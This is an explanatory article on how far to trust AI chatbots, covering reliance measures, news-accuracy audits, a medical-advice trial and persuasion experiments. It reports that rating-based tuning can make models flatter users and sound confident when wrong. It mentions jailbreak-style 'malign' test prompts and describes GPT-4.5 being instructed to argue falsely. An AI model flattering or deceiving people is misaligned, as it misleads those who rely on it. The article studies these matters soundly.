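# How far to trust AI chatbots for information, emotional support and companionship

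## What does it mean to rely on a chatbot the right amount?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. People ask them about the news, symptoms, tax forms and quarrels with relatives, and some people also talk to them for company. Each time, they have to decide, usually without much thought, whether to accept what the chatbot offers. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts good help and rejects or checks bad help.

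### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of text by having it predict each next word or fragment of a word, then adjusting the numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write an answer, the program predicts the next fragment, picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

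A model fresh from this training continues text rather than answering questions helpfully, so developers tune it further. People compare or rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people rated well. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can also reward correct results directly. Many chatbots add web search, which puts text from web pages into the model's input, and memory, which does the same with notes from earlier conversations. Search can supply facts newer than the training text, but the model still produces its answer fragment by fragment and can garble a good page or draw on a bad one.

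A chatbot's answer can be fluent and false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are equally good English, and a model is more likely to produce the first because its training text repeats that fact many times. There is little training text on an obscure court case or a rare drug interaction, so an invented answer may be about as probable as the correct one and read just as smoothly. People who don't know something often hesitate or go vague, but a chatbot's fluency varies much less with its accuracy, which makes it a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, reports that people often treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs that it is accurate.

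Tuning a model on human ratings can make this worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. The same ratings can also teach a model to flatter. The paper cites the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Professional knowledge helps only if something prompts a person to use it. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but a well-formed citation doesn't prompt them to check.

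### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A chatbot's trustworthiness is how well it actually serves the purpose at hand. Trust is a person's attitude, and reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an answer or acting on advice.

The standard account of the difference between trusting a machine and relying on it comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review written with autopilots and industrial controllers in mind. They define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could come to harm. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which leads to an intention to use the machine, and then to use if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts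 a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also use a machine they don't fully trust. A student with ten minutes to a deadline, for example, may paste in an answer that he half suspects is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that how much people trust a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they check its answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them students and daily users, how far they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The statistical margin ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so a weak link in either direction remains possible. The survey also relied on self-reports, with one question each for trust and checking, and people may overstate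 how often they check. Still, the result weakens the case for inferring people's reliance from their trust ratings. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach the same view from a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. They point out that people can give a high trust rating to a system that merely agrees with them, and that the rating won't show whether they followed its advice in the right cases.

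The terms for relying too much or too little on a machine are older than chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because people have learned to ignore its warnings after repeated false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a user who accepts too much from a badly designed system is not solely at fault.

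Lee and See give examples of both misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See attribute such cases partly to poor calibration, which means that people think a machine is more or less reliable than it is.

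People who readily trust machines can also be good at catching their failures. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

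### Counting the errors

For questions with right answers, the overreliance rate is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

A user can know how accurate a chatbot is on average and still rely on it badly if she can't tell which answers are wrong. For example, if a chatbot answers 85 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who knows this might accept 85 answers and reject 15. If she picks the 85 at random, she will on average accept about 72 of the 85 right answers and about 13 of the 15 wrong ones. Her overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is then 85%, and her underreliance rate, the share of right answers she rejects, is 15%.

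She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case. The table compares her with four other users of the same chatbot.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 85) | Wrong answers accepted (of 15) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 85 at random | about 72 | about 13 | 85% | 15% |
| Accepts 40 at random | 34 | 6 | 40% | 60% |
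| Accepts everything | 85 | 15 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts 85, sorting fairly well | 80 | 5 | 33% | 6% |
| Accepts 85, sorting perfectly | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If someone accepts a chatbot's answers at random, the share of wrong answers they accept (overreliance) and the share of right answers they reject (underreliance) add up to 100%, however accurate the chatbot is. Becoming more wary lowers the first rate and raises the second by the same amount. The sum falls below 100% only when a person accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A study that reports only overreliance can therefore make general suspicion look like an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

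The rates have a defect of their own, which is that they don't account for what happens after a rejection. Suppose the user falls back on her own answers, which are right 60% of the time. Accepting 85 at random leaves her with about 81 correct answers, the 72 she accepted plus 9 of her own. Accepting everything would leave her with 85. If she can't check the answers or tell good ones from bad, accepting everything is her best policy, yet it gives her the worst possible overreliance rate. Passi and colleagues quote a starker example from other researchers, in which the person has been right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999%. An unsure person who goes with the machine has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to judge the strategy by whether the machine was more likely to be right at the time.

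Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this complaint into a formal proposal. They had noticed a contradiction in published experiments. People with AI help often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet the usual count put most of the damage down to wrong recommendations that people accepted, which it labels overreliance. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, then split the shortfall into two parts:

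- Reliance loss is what even the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as this person does.
- Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

Under this scheme, nearly all of our random accepter's loss is discrimination loss, provided the answers contain enough clues for someone to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Telling her to trust the chatbot a little more or less would hardly help. The proposal seems right to me as a diagnosis, but it is hard to apply, because the experimenter must know what the person would have answered alone and what an ideal judge could have concluded from the evidence.

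Users can decide which answers to trust with less effort than scrutinising every sentence. They can trust particular functions of a machine instead of the whole, which Lee and See call specificity. Suppose the 100 questions include 60 on familiar subjects, where the chatbot is right 57 times, and 40 on obscure ones, where it is right 28 times. A user who knows only this can accept the answers on familiar subjects and look up the rest. She then accepts 3 of the chatbot's 15 wrong answers, but has to do 40 searches.

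Published overreliance rates need careful reading because researchers divide by different things. Many count only cases where the person first gave a different answer, reasoning that agreement may be coincidence. Suppose someone answers 100 true-or-false questions alone and then sees the chatbot's answers, 15 of which are wrong. He had already made 10 of those mistakes himself, and he switches to the chatbot's answer on 3 of the other 5. If all the chatbot's wrong answers count, his overreliance rate is 13 out of 15, or 87%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) would count only the 5 wrong answers he first disagreed with and get 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides by every initial disagreement, including those where the chatbot was right. With 20 initial disagreements in all, the rate would be 15%. Counting only initial disagreements better isolates the chatbot's influence. But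 people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and for them the share of all wrong answers accepted is the more natural measure.

Even that measure treats an answer as either right or wrong. But a chatbot's reply may contain eight sound claims and one bad one, and a reader may accept some and reject others. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simpler material, such as classifying birds or predicting loan approvals, and 20 of the 22 recruited novices or online crowd workers. These experiments are better evidence for the distinctions above than for any particular rate for chatbots.

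### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

So far "trust" has meant an expectation that a machine will do its job. Some philosophers think trust requires more than this. The argument goes back to Baier's essay on trust between people, *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily habits. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They relied on his regularity, whereas trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will, which leaves a person open to betrayal. People can also rely on someone they don't trust. After a poisoning scare, they may keep buying from the local shop because they must, relying on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits even though they no longer trust anyone in the supply chain.

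Several writers on AI ethics argue that people can only rely on a chatbot, not trust it. They hold that AI systems lack the mental states, such as good will, or the moral agency that trust between people requires, so someone who "trusts" a chatbot is mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answers that the argument uses a definition of trust that does not work well even for people. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, and professionals may trust one another's competence with little thought of affection or morals. Ferrario therefore starts from reliance, since nobody disputes that we rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. Trust is then a property of reliance that comes in degrees, roughly how little monitoring the reliance involves. Someone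 who checks none of a chatbot's citations relies on it with higher trust than someone who checks them all. High trust is good when the chatbot's real capabilities justify it, because checking takes time.

Researchers can measure this version of trust, but it departs from what people seem to mean by the word, since in Pyae's survey those who reported more trust did not report less checking. It also leaves out betrayal, which Baier was right to think important. Lee and See partly fill this gap. They write that automation has no intentions but carries those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human traits such as speech. A company that promised to keep intimate conversations private and then sold them would have betrayed its users in Baier's full sense, even if software itself cannot betray anyone. This matters little when someone asks a chatbot about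 train times, but more when they turn to it believing that it cares about them (whether something without good will could be a friend is a further dispute).

### When there is no answer key

Baier also observes that trust has three places: one person trusts another *with* something. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep the secret, and usually not to step in and fix things. With a factual question, what a person puts in the chatbot's hands is a belief, and somebody can look up whether the belief is true. A man who lies awake after a row with his sister and types out the whole story is handing over his mood, and perhaps some of his relationship with her. Nobody can mark the reply as right or wrong. (Parts of it, maybe. If the chatbot tells him that a double dose of his sleeping pills is safe, the answer key is back.)

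Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcomes. Reliance is appropriate if the person relied on the chatbot and got the result they wanted, and it is overreliance if they did not get that result. Underreliance means the person did not rely on the chatbot and missed a good result that only it would have brought. Researchers would measure these outcomes with mood surveys, stress and anxiety scales, and follow-ups days or weeks later.

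The shift looks unavoidable, but the definitions are rough. If a widow talks to a chatbot every evening for a month and is still grieving at the end, that does not show she relied on it too much, since she might have grieved as much or more without it. To find out, researchers have to compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial, which assigns people to one group or the other by chance. "The result they wanted" is also ambiguous. The man with the sister may want to sleep tonight and also want to be on speaking terms with her by Christmas, and a reply that soothes him by taking his side could help him sleep but make it harder to reconcile with her.

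Following research on decisions, Ferrario contrasts relying on a system with relying on oneself, and extends this contrast to companionship and mental health. But when people seek comfort, the more important alternative to a chatbot is often another person. An hour with a chatbot means something different for someone who would otherwise have called a friend than for someone who had nobody to call.

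We also can't judge comfort from a chatbot one conversation at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which the chatbot takes over what a person would otherwise do for themselves or, with emotional support, may displace their human connections. Either can occur without the other. A person could have a hundred late-night conversations with a chatbot, all of them kind and sensible, and still end up seeing less of their friends.

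## How accurate are chatbots on news and health questions?

One person in ten now uses a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The report draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Use is lowest in the UK, at 4%, and has reached 14% in South Korea. Only 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news.

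About 20% of people trust the news that chatbots give, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots for news and 17% among those who don't. Since non-users make up nine-tenths of the sample, the overall 20% mostly reflects their views. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots for news makes people trust them more or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them. Users also follow the news more closely than most people do.

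Some press coverage of the survey made these users look more careless than they had reported being. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says in its summary that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". The 44% is a share of active users, but the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Among users, 42% say they always or often click through, and 42% of 9% is about 4%. Search-engine users report clicking about as often (44%) and social media users somewhat less (36%). All these click-through figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how often people click.

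### What journalists found in the answers of 2025

In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large test of chatbots' answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers based the questions on what audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to just over 3,000 answers, but the headline percentages are based only on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

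The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which chatbot had written each one. They judged whether each answer was accurate, whether its cited sources supported its claims, whether it presented opinion as fact, whether it slanted the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. On each criterion, they could rate the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant errors that could materially mislead a reader.

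The headline figure of 45% covers every answer with at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%, with some answers having more than one of these problems. Because the 45% includes accurate answers with other problems, the 20% is closer to the share of answers that were false. The four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three. Without Gemini, the headline figure would drop to about 34%.

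Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Other errors are harder to explain. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days, but when broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini twice rejected the question as a misunderstanding and suggested that science fiction films might have caused it.

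The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and their journalists often judged how chatbots had handled their own employer's reporting. Each question also began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. However, broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks during the test, which should have helped the chatbots. I think a more serious limitation for anyone choosing between a chatbot and an alternative is that the EBU did not have the journalists rate search engine results for the same 30 questions.

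These results also come from 2025 models, which were already changing. The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 answers, then 237), and the questions and product versions differed somewhat. By the time the audit came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free ChatGPT.

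### Same-day news in 2026

A newer test, from February 2026, had mostly better results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned same-day stories from six BBC services into 2,100 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five options and was about a detail, such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. The models could not have learned the answers in training, so they had to find them on the web.

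Four of the six systems got more than 90% of the five-option multiple-choice questions right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6% and Grok 4 with 95.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate than Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. Earlier systems scored roughly 70–80% on comparable tests. People who ask chatbots about the news don't supply answer options, and when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average and by 11 to 13 for the best systems.

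Most errors came from the search rather than from misreading. In 39% of the wrong answers, the system found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it answered from a different source on the same subject. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives an example. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. One model found the commonly quoted 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. The test counted this as a mistake because it took the BBC's figure as correct, though it is partly a disagreement between two sources. Such substitutions help explain why accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% everywhere else. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

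The systems did far worse when the question itself contained a mistake. The researchers altered one detail in some of the English questions, for instance by crediting a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the accurate questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Noticing the mistake and finding the right answer were partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly, whereas Grok 4 flagged 59% and still had the best score. People often misremember the news, so they can ask such questions by accident, for example by asking why a minister resigned when she was dismissed.

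### Questions built on known falsehoods

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on false claims. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten that are circulating online and put each to every chatbot in three ways. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt is a request for details that assumes the claim is true, and the "malign" prompt is an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. The analysts then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, gave no real answer, or repeated it. They count a claim as repeated even if the chatbot added a word of caution.

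| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. The share debunking those claims also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, a change that NewsGuard links to the arrival of live web search. When non-answers are counted as failures, NewsGuard (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions that the chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. That is well short of a doubling, and some of the increase may come from chatbots attempting hard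 questions that they would earlier have declined. Which measure matters most depends on how a non-answer affects users. They may look elsewhere, which they probably won't do after a false answer.

The middle rows show why a single round shouldn't be given much weight. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers out of 330 (28%) in June, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20% a month later. In August it was 35%. These swings are probably too large to come from chatbots improving and then worsening within a summer. A more likely cause is that each round tests only ten claims, and some are harder than others. Even with 330 answers, one convincing fake that most chatbots repeat can raise the rate sharply.

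The later figures don't establish a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026, lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. The company tested the same eleven chatbots again in May, but its public announcement of that round, on 8 June, gives no overall rate. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these results, because it licenses its data to AI developers and now runs its own news chatbot, which it promotes by quoting the 35% figure for its competitors.

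Chatbots did much better in a joint test by NewsGuard and the American public radio network NPR. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. There were two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July the researchers asked the six most used chatbots in the United States all 30 questions, with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

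NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with a correct yes or no or a direct challenge to the premise, then analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this counted as muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a report that the magazine *Le Point* had never published, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

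Unlike the EBU, NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that some search engines print above their results failed more often than the links. The rule was generous to the search engines, since one sound link among several bad ones was enough for a pass. However, one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have worsened the group's results on stories from the Kremlin. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, took the results to mean that a chatbot with web search is a good place to start looking into such stories.

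The rise from 65% debunked in NewsGuard's August 2025 test to three-quarters in the NPR test of July 2026 is weak evidence of progress. The NPR test left out the malign prompts and the less popular chatbots, and used only state propaganda that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. Chatbots had also debunked 75% in NewsGuard's own July 2025 round.

None of these percentages measures how often a chatbot gets an ordinary question wrong. The testers choose false claims that are in circulation, and most questions people ask are not about such claims. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 in every 100 news questions rest on a circulating falsehood, and that a chatbot fails on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Its everyday error rate would be 5.5%. If its failure rate on falsehoods doubled to 60%, the everyday rate would rise only to 6.1%. To calculate a real everyday rate, researchers would need a representative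 sample of what people ask, and the NewsGuard and NPR tests were not designed to provide one. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts because real users arrive with assumptions and agendas. That is true and a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't show how many users do so.

In tests of this kind, chatbots seem to be weak on false claims that no one has yet published a correction to. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, many of them about images and video. For instance, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. After Full Fact published its articles, the models often corrected themselves and cited the articles.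 Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate. It also accessed the models through a channel for software developers, and both Google and OpenAI objected that this is not what ordinary users get. Google added that its consumer version debunked the same claims when the company tried them.

### Health advice: the model alone and the person using it

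In all these tests, researchers or journalists asked the questions and judged the answers. An ordinary person has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to do with the reply. An Oxford-led team tested how much this matters for health advice.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned some participants to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for many was a search engine.

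When the researchers gave the full descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They were much worse at deciding how urgent a problem was, choosing the right course of action in only 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people without a model.

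The conversations suggest why the models' knowledge did not reach people. People often left out important symptoms, as they might with a doctor, but a doctor would have asked about them. The models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, and people did not reliably pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same signs of a bleed on the brain, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room, the other to seek emergency care.

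The participants were not ill and followed a written script, which may have made them less careful than someone with real chest pain. The script also listed their symptoms, which may have made the task easier. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may well be better at drawing out missing symptoms, and that could matter more to patients than a higher score on a medical exam. But a higher exam score would not show that a model had improved in this way. In this trial, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% appeared only when real people asked the questions, and tests with simulated patients did not predict it either.

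The result is also relevant to the news audits. If a chatbot answers 95% of well-formed questions correctly, people who ask vaguely or misread the reply may end up with the right answer less often than that. The accuracy figures also don't measure how often people notice a wrong answer.

### From an average to a single answer

If a chatbot is wrong on 5% of news questions, 5% is a fair estimate of the chance that a particular answer is wrong, provided the user knows nothing else about it. But she usually knows what kind of question she asked, and reliability varies with the question. In the EBU audit, excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots had the most trouble with fast-moving stories, intricate timelines and questions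 that mix fact with opinion. The average therefore understates the risk of error for a question about this morning's earthquake and overstates it for one about where Elon Musk was born.

Longer answers are also more likely to include an unsupported claim. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI summaries. If such claims were scattered at random, an answer with eight claims would have about a 61% chance of including at least one (1 − (8/9)⁸). They probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the chance lower. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation rather than being invented, so this is not the chance that an answer contains a falsehood. Still, a low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer, so readers need to know which one a percentage measures.

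An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, though some do far more harm than others. As a rough rule, checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. At a 5% error rate, a two-minute check that would reliably catch a mistake is worthwhile if the mistake would waste more than 40 minutes. By this rule, the name of a film director wouldn't be worth checking, but whether two medicines are safe to take together would be, even if the chatbot were wrong only once in ten thousand answers.

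## Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Most people don't have time to check every answer, so they need a way to pick out the doubtful ones. Usually they have only the chatbot's own words to go on. Over time they may also get a sense of how often it makes mistakes, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn to tell when a chatbot is wrong. People came to discount an assistant that kept making mistakes if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. If they didn't, they found an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four about as convincing as one that had been right every time.

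### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. The students got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was in fact OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time with one group of students, twice with another group, and never with a third. In all three groups it agreed with the student's own answer in two of these four conversations and disagreed in the other two, so the less accurate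 advisors did not disagree with students more often than the accurate ones. After each conversation the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant always argued against the student's first answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched. In the first experiment, students felt very unsure about this last question, and the assistant was right about half the time. The second experiment was the same except that students never saw the correct answers.

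The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. It was also a harder test of the assistant's influence, because the last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Anyone who switched was giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared the model with human advisers. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

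| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident, correct students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: confident, correct students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: confident adults, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: confident adults, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

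When students in the third experiment got feedback, they followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record (67% versus 21%). Without feedback, they followed the bad one slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Feedback helped less when people had no firm view. In the first experiment, 61% of unsure students accepted the assistant's answer to a fifth question after seeing it get four in a row wrong. Some might have switched to its answer anyway, since the researchers put the chance rate for these students at about 40%. The students also rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which is another reason not to infer people's behavior from the trust they report.

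Everyone in the 67% gave up a correct answer. Feedback had accurately shown them that the assistant had been reliable so far, and they believed it on the one occasion when it was wrong. This wasn't foolish, because the assistant had already corrected them twice on questions where they had been confident and mistaken. Feedback improved their sense of how reliable the assistant was overall (calibration) but not their ability to tell when it was wrong (discrimination).

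In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant came to agree with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Although they often resisted false arguments, by the last conversation they were no warier of the assistant that had made them than of the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

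People's trust mostly started high and fell when they saw mistakes. The researchers had expected it to start low and grow as an assistant proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the model in their first conversation switched to its answer.

### Human advisers, and the advantage of being right

In the fourth experiment, the human advisers were other participants. They got the same instructions as the model, which was now GPT-5, and argued for answers the researchers had picked. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% of the time when it was a human. A good record also helped the model more than the human advisers, as the table shows.

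The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. They may have deferred to it for that reason, or because it argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. When arguing for the right answer, human advisers made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, and the model did so in about 5%. The human advisers were strangers who often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising, so the 65% is weak evidence of how people would treat a pharmacist or a well-informed friend.

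Jones and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are harder for a chatbot to defend than true ones, which could help people catch errors by arguing with it. In conversations where the assistant's record could not have affected the result, it won people over 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. Almost all of this difference came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% sure of her answer and 17 points for someone who is 90% sure. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where being right gave the assistant hardly any advantage. Confidence was also a poor sign of accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

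GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it had to argue for. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it is on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations. For 11 of the 30 questions, it never abandoned the false answer. Students who described themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead.

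These results have several limits. The comparison between feedback and no feedback included only psychology students at one American university, who answered two-option puzzles in a single session and earned nothing extra for being right. The model was also trying to persuade them. A chatbot that makes a mistake without trying to persuade anyone might hedge, or back down when someone objects.

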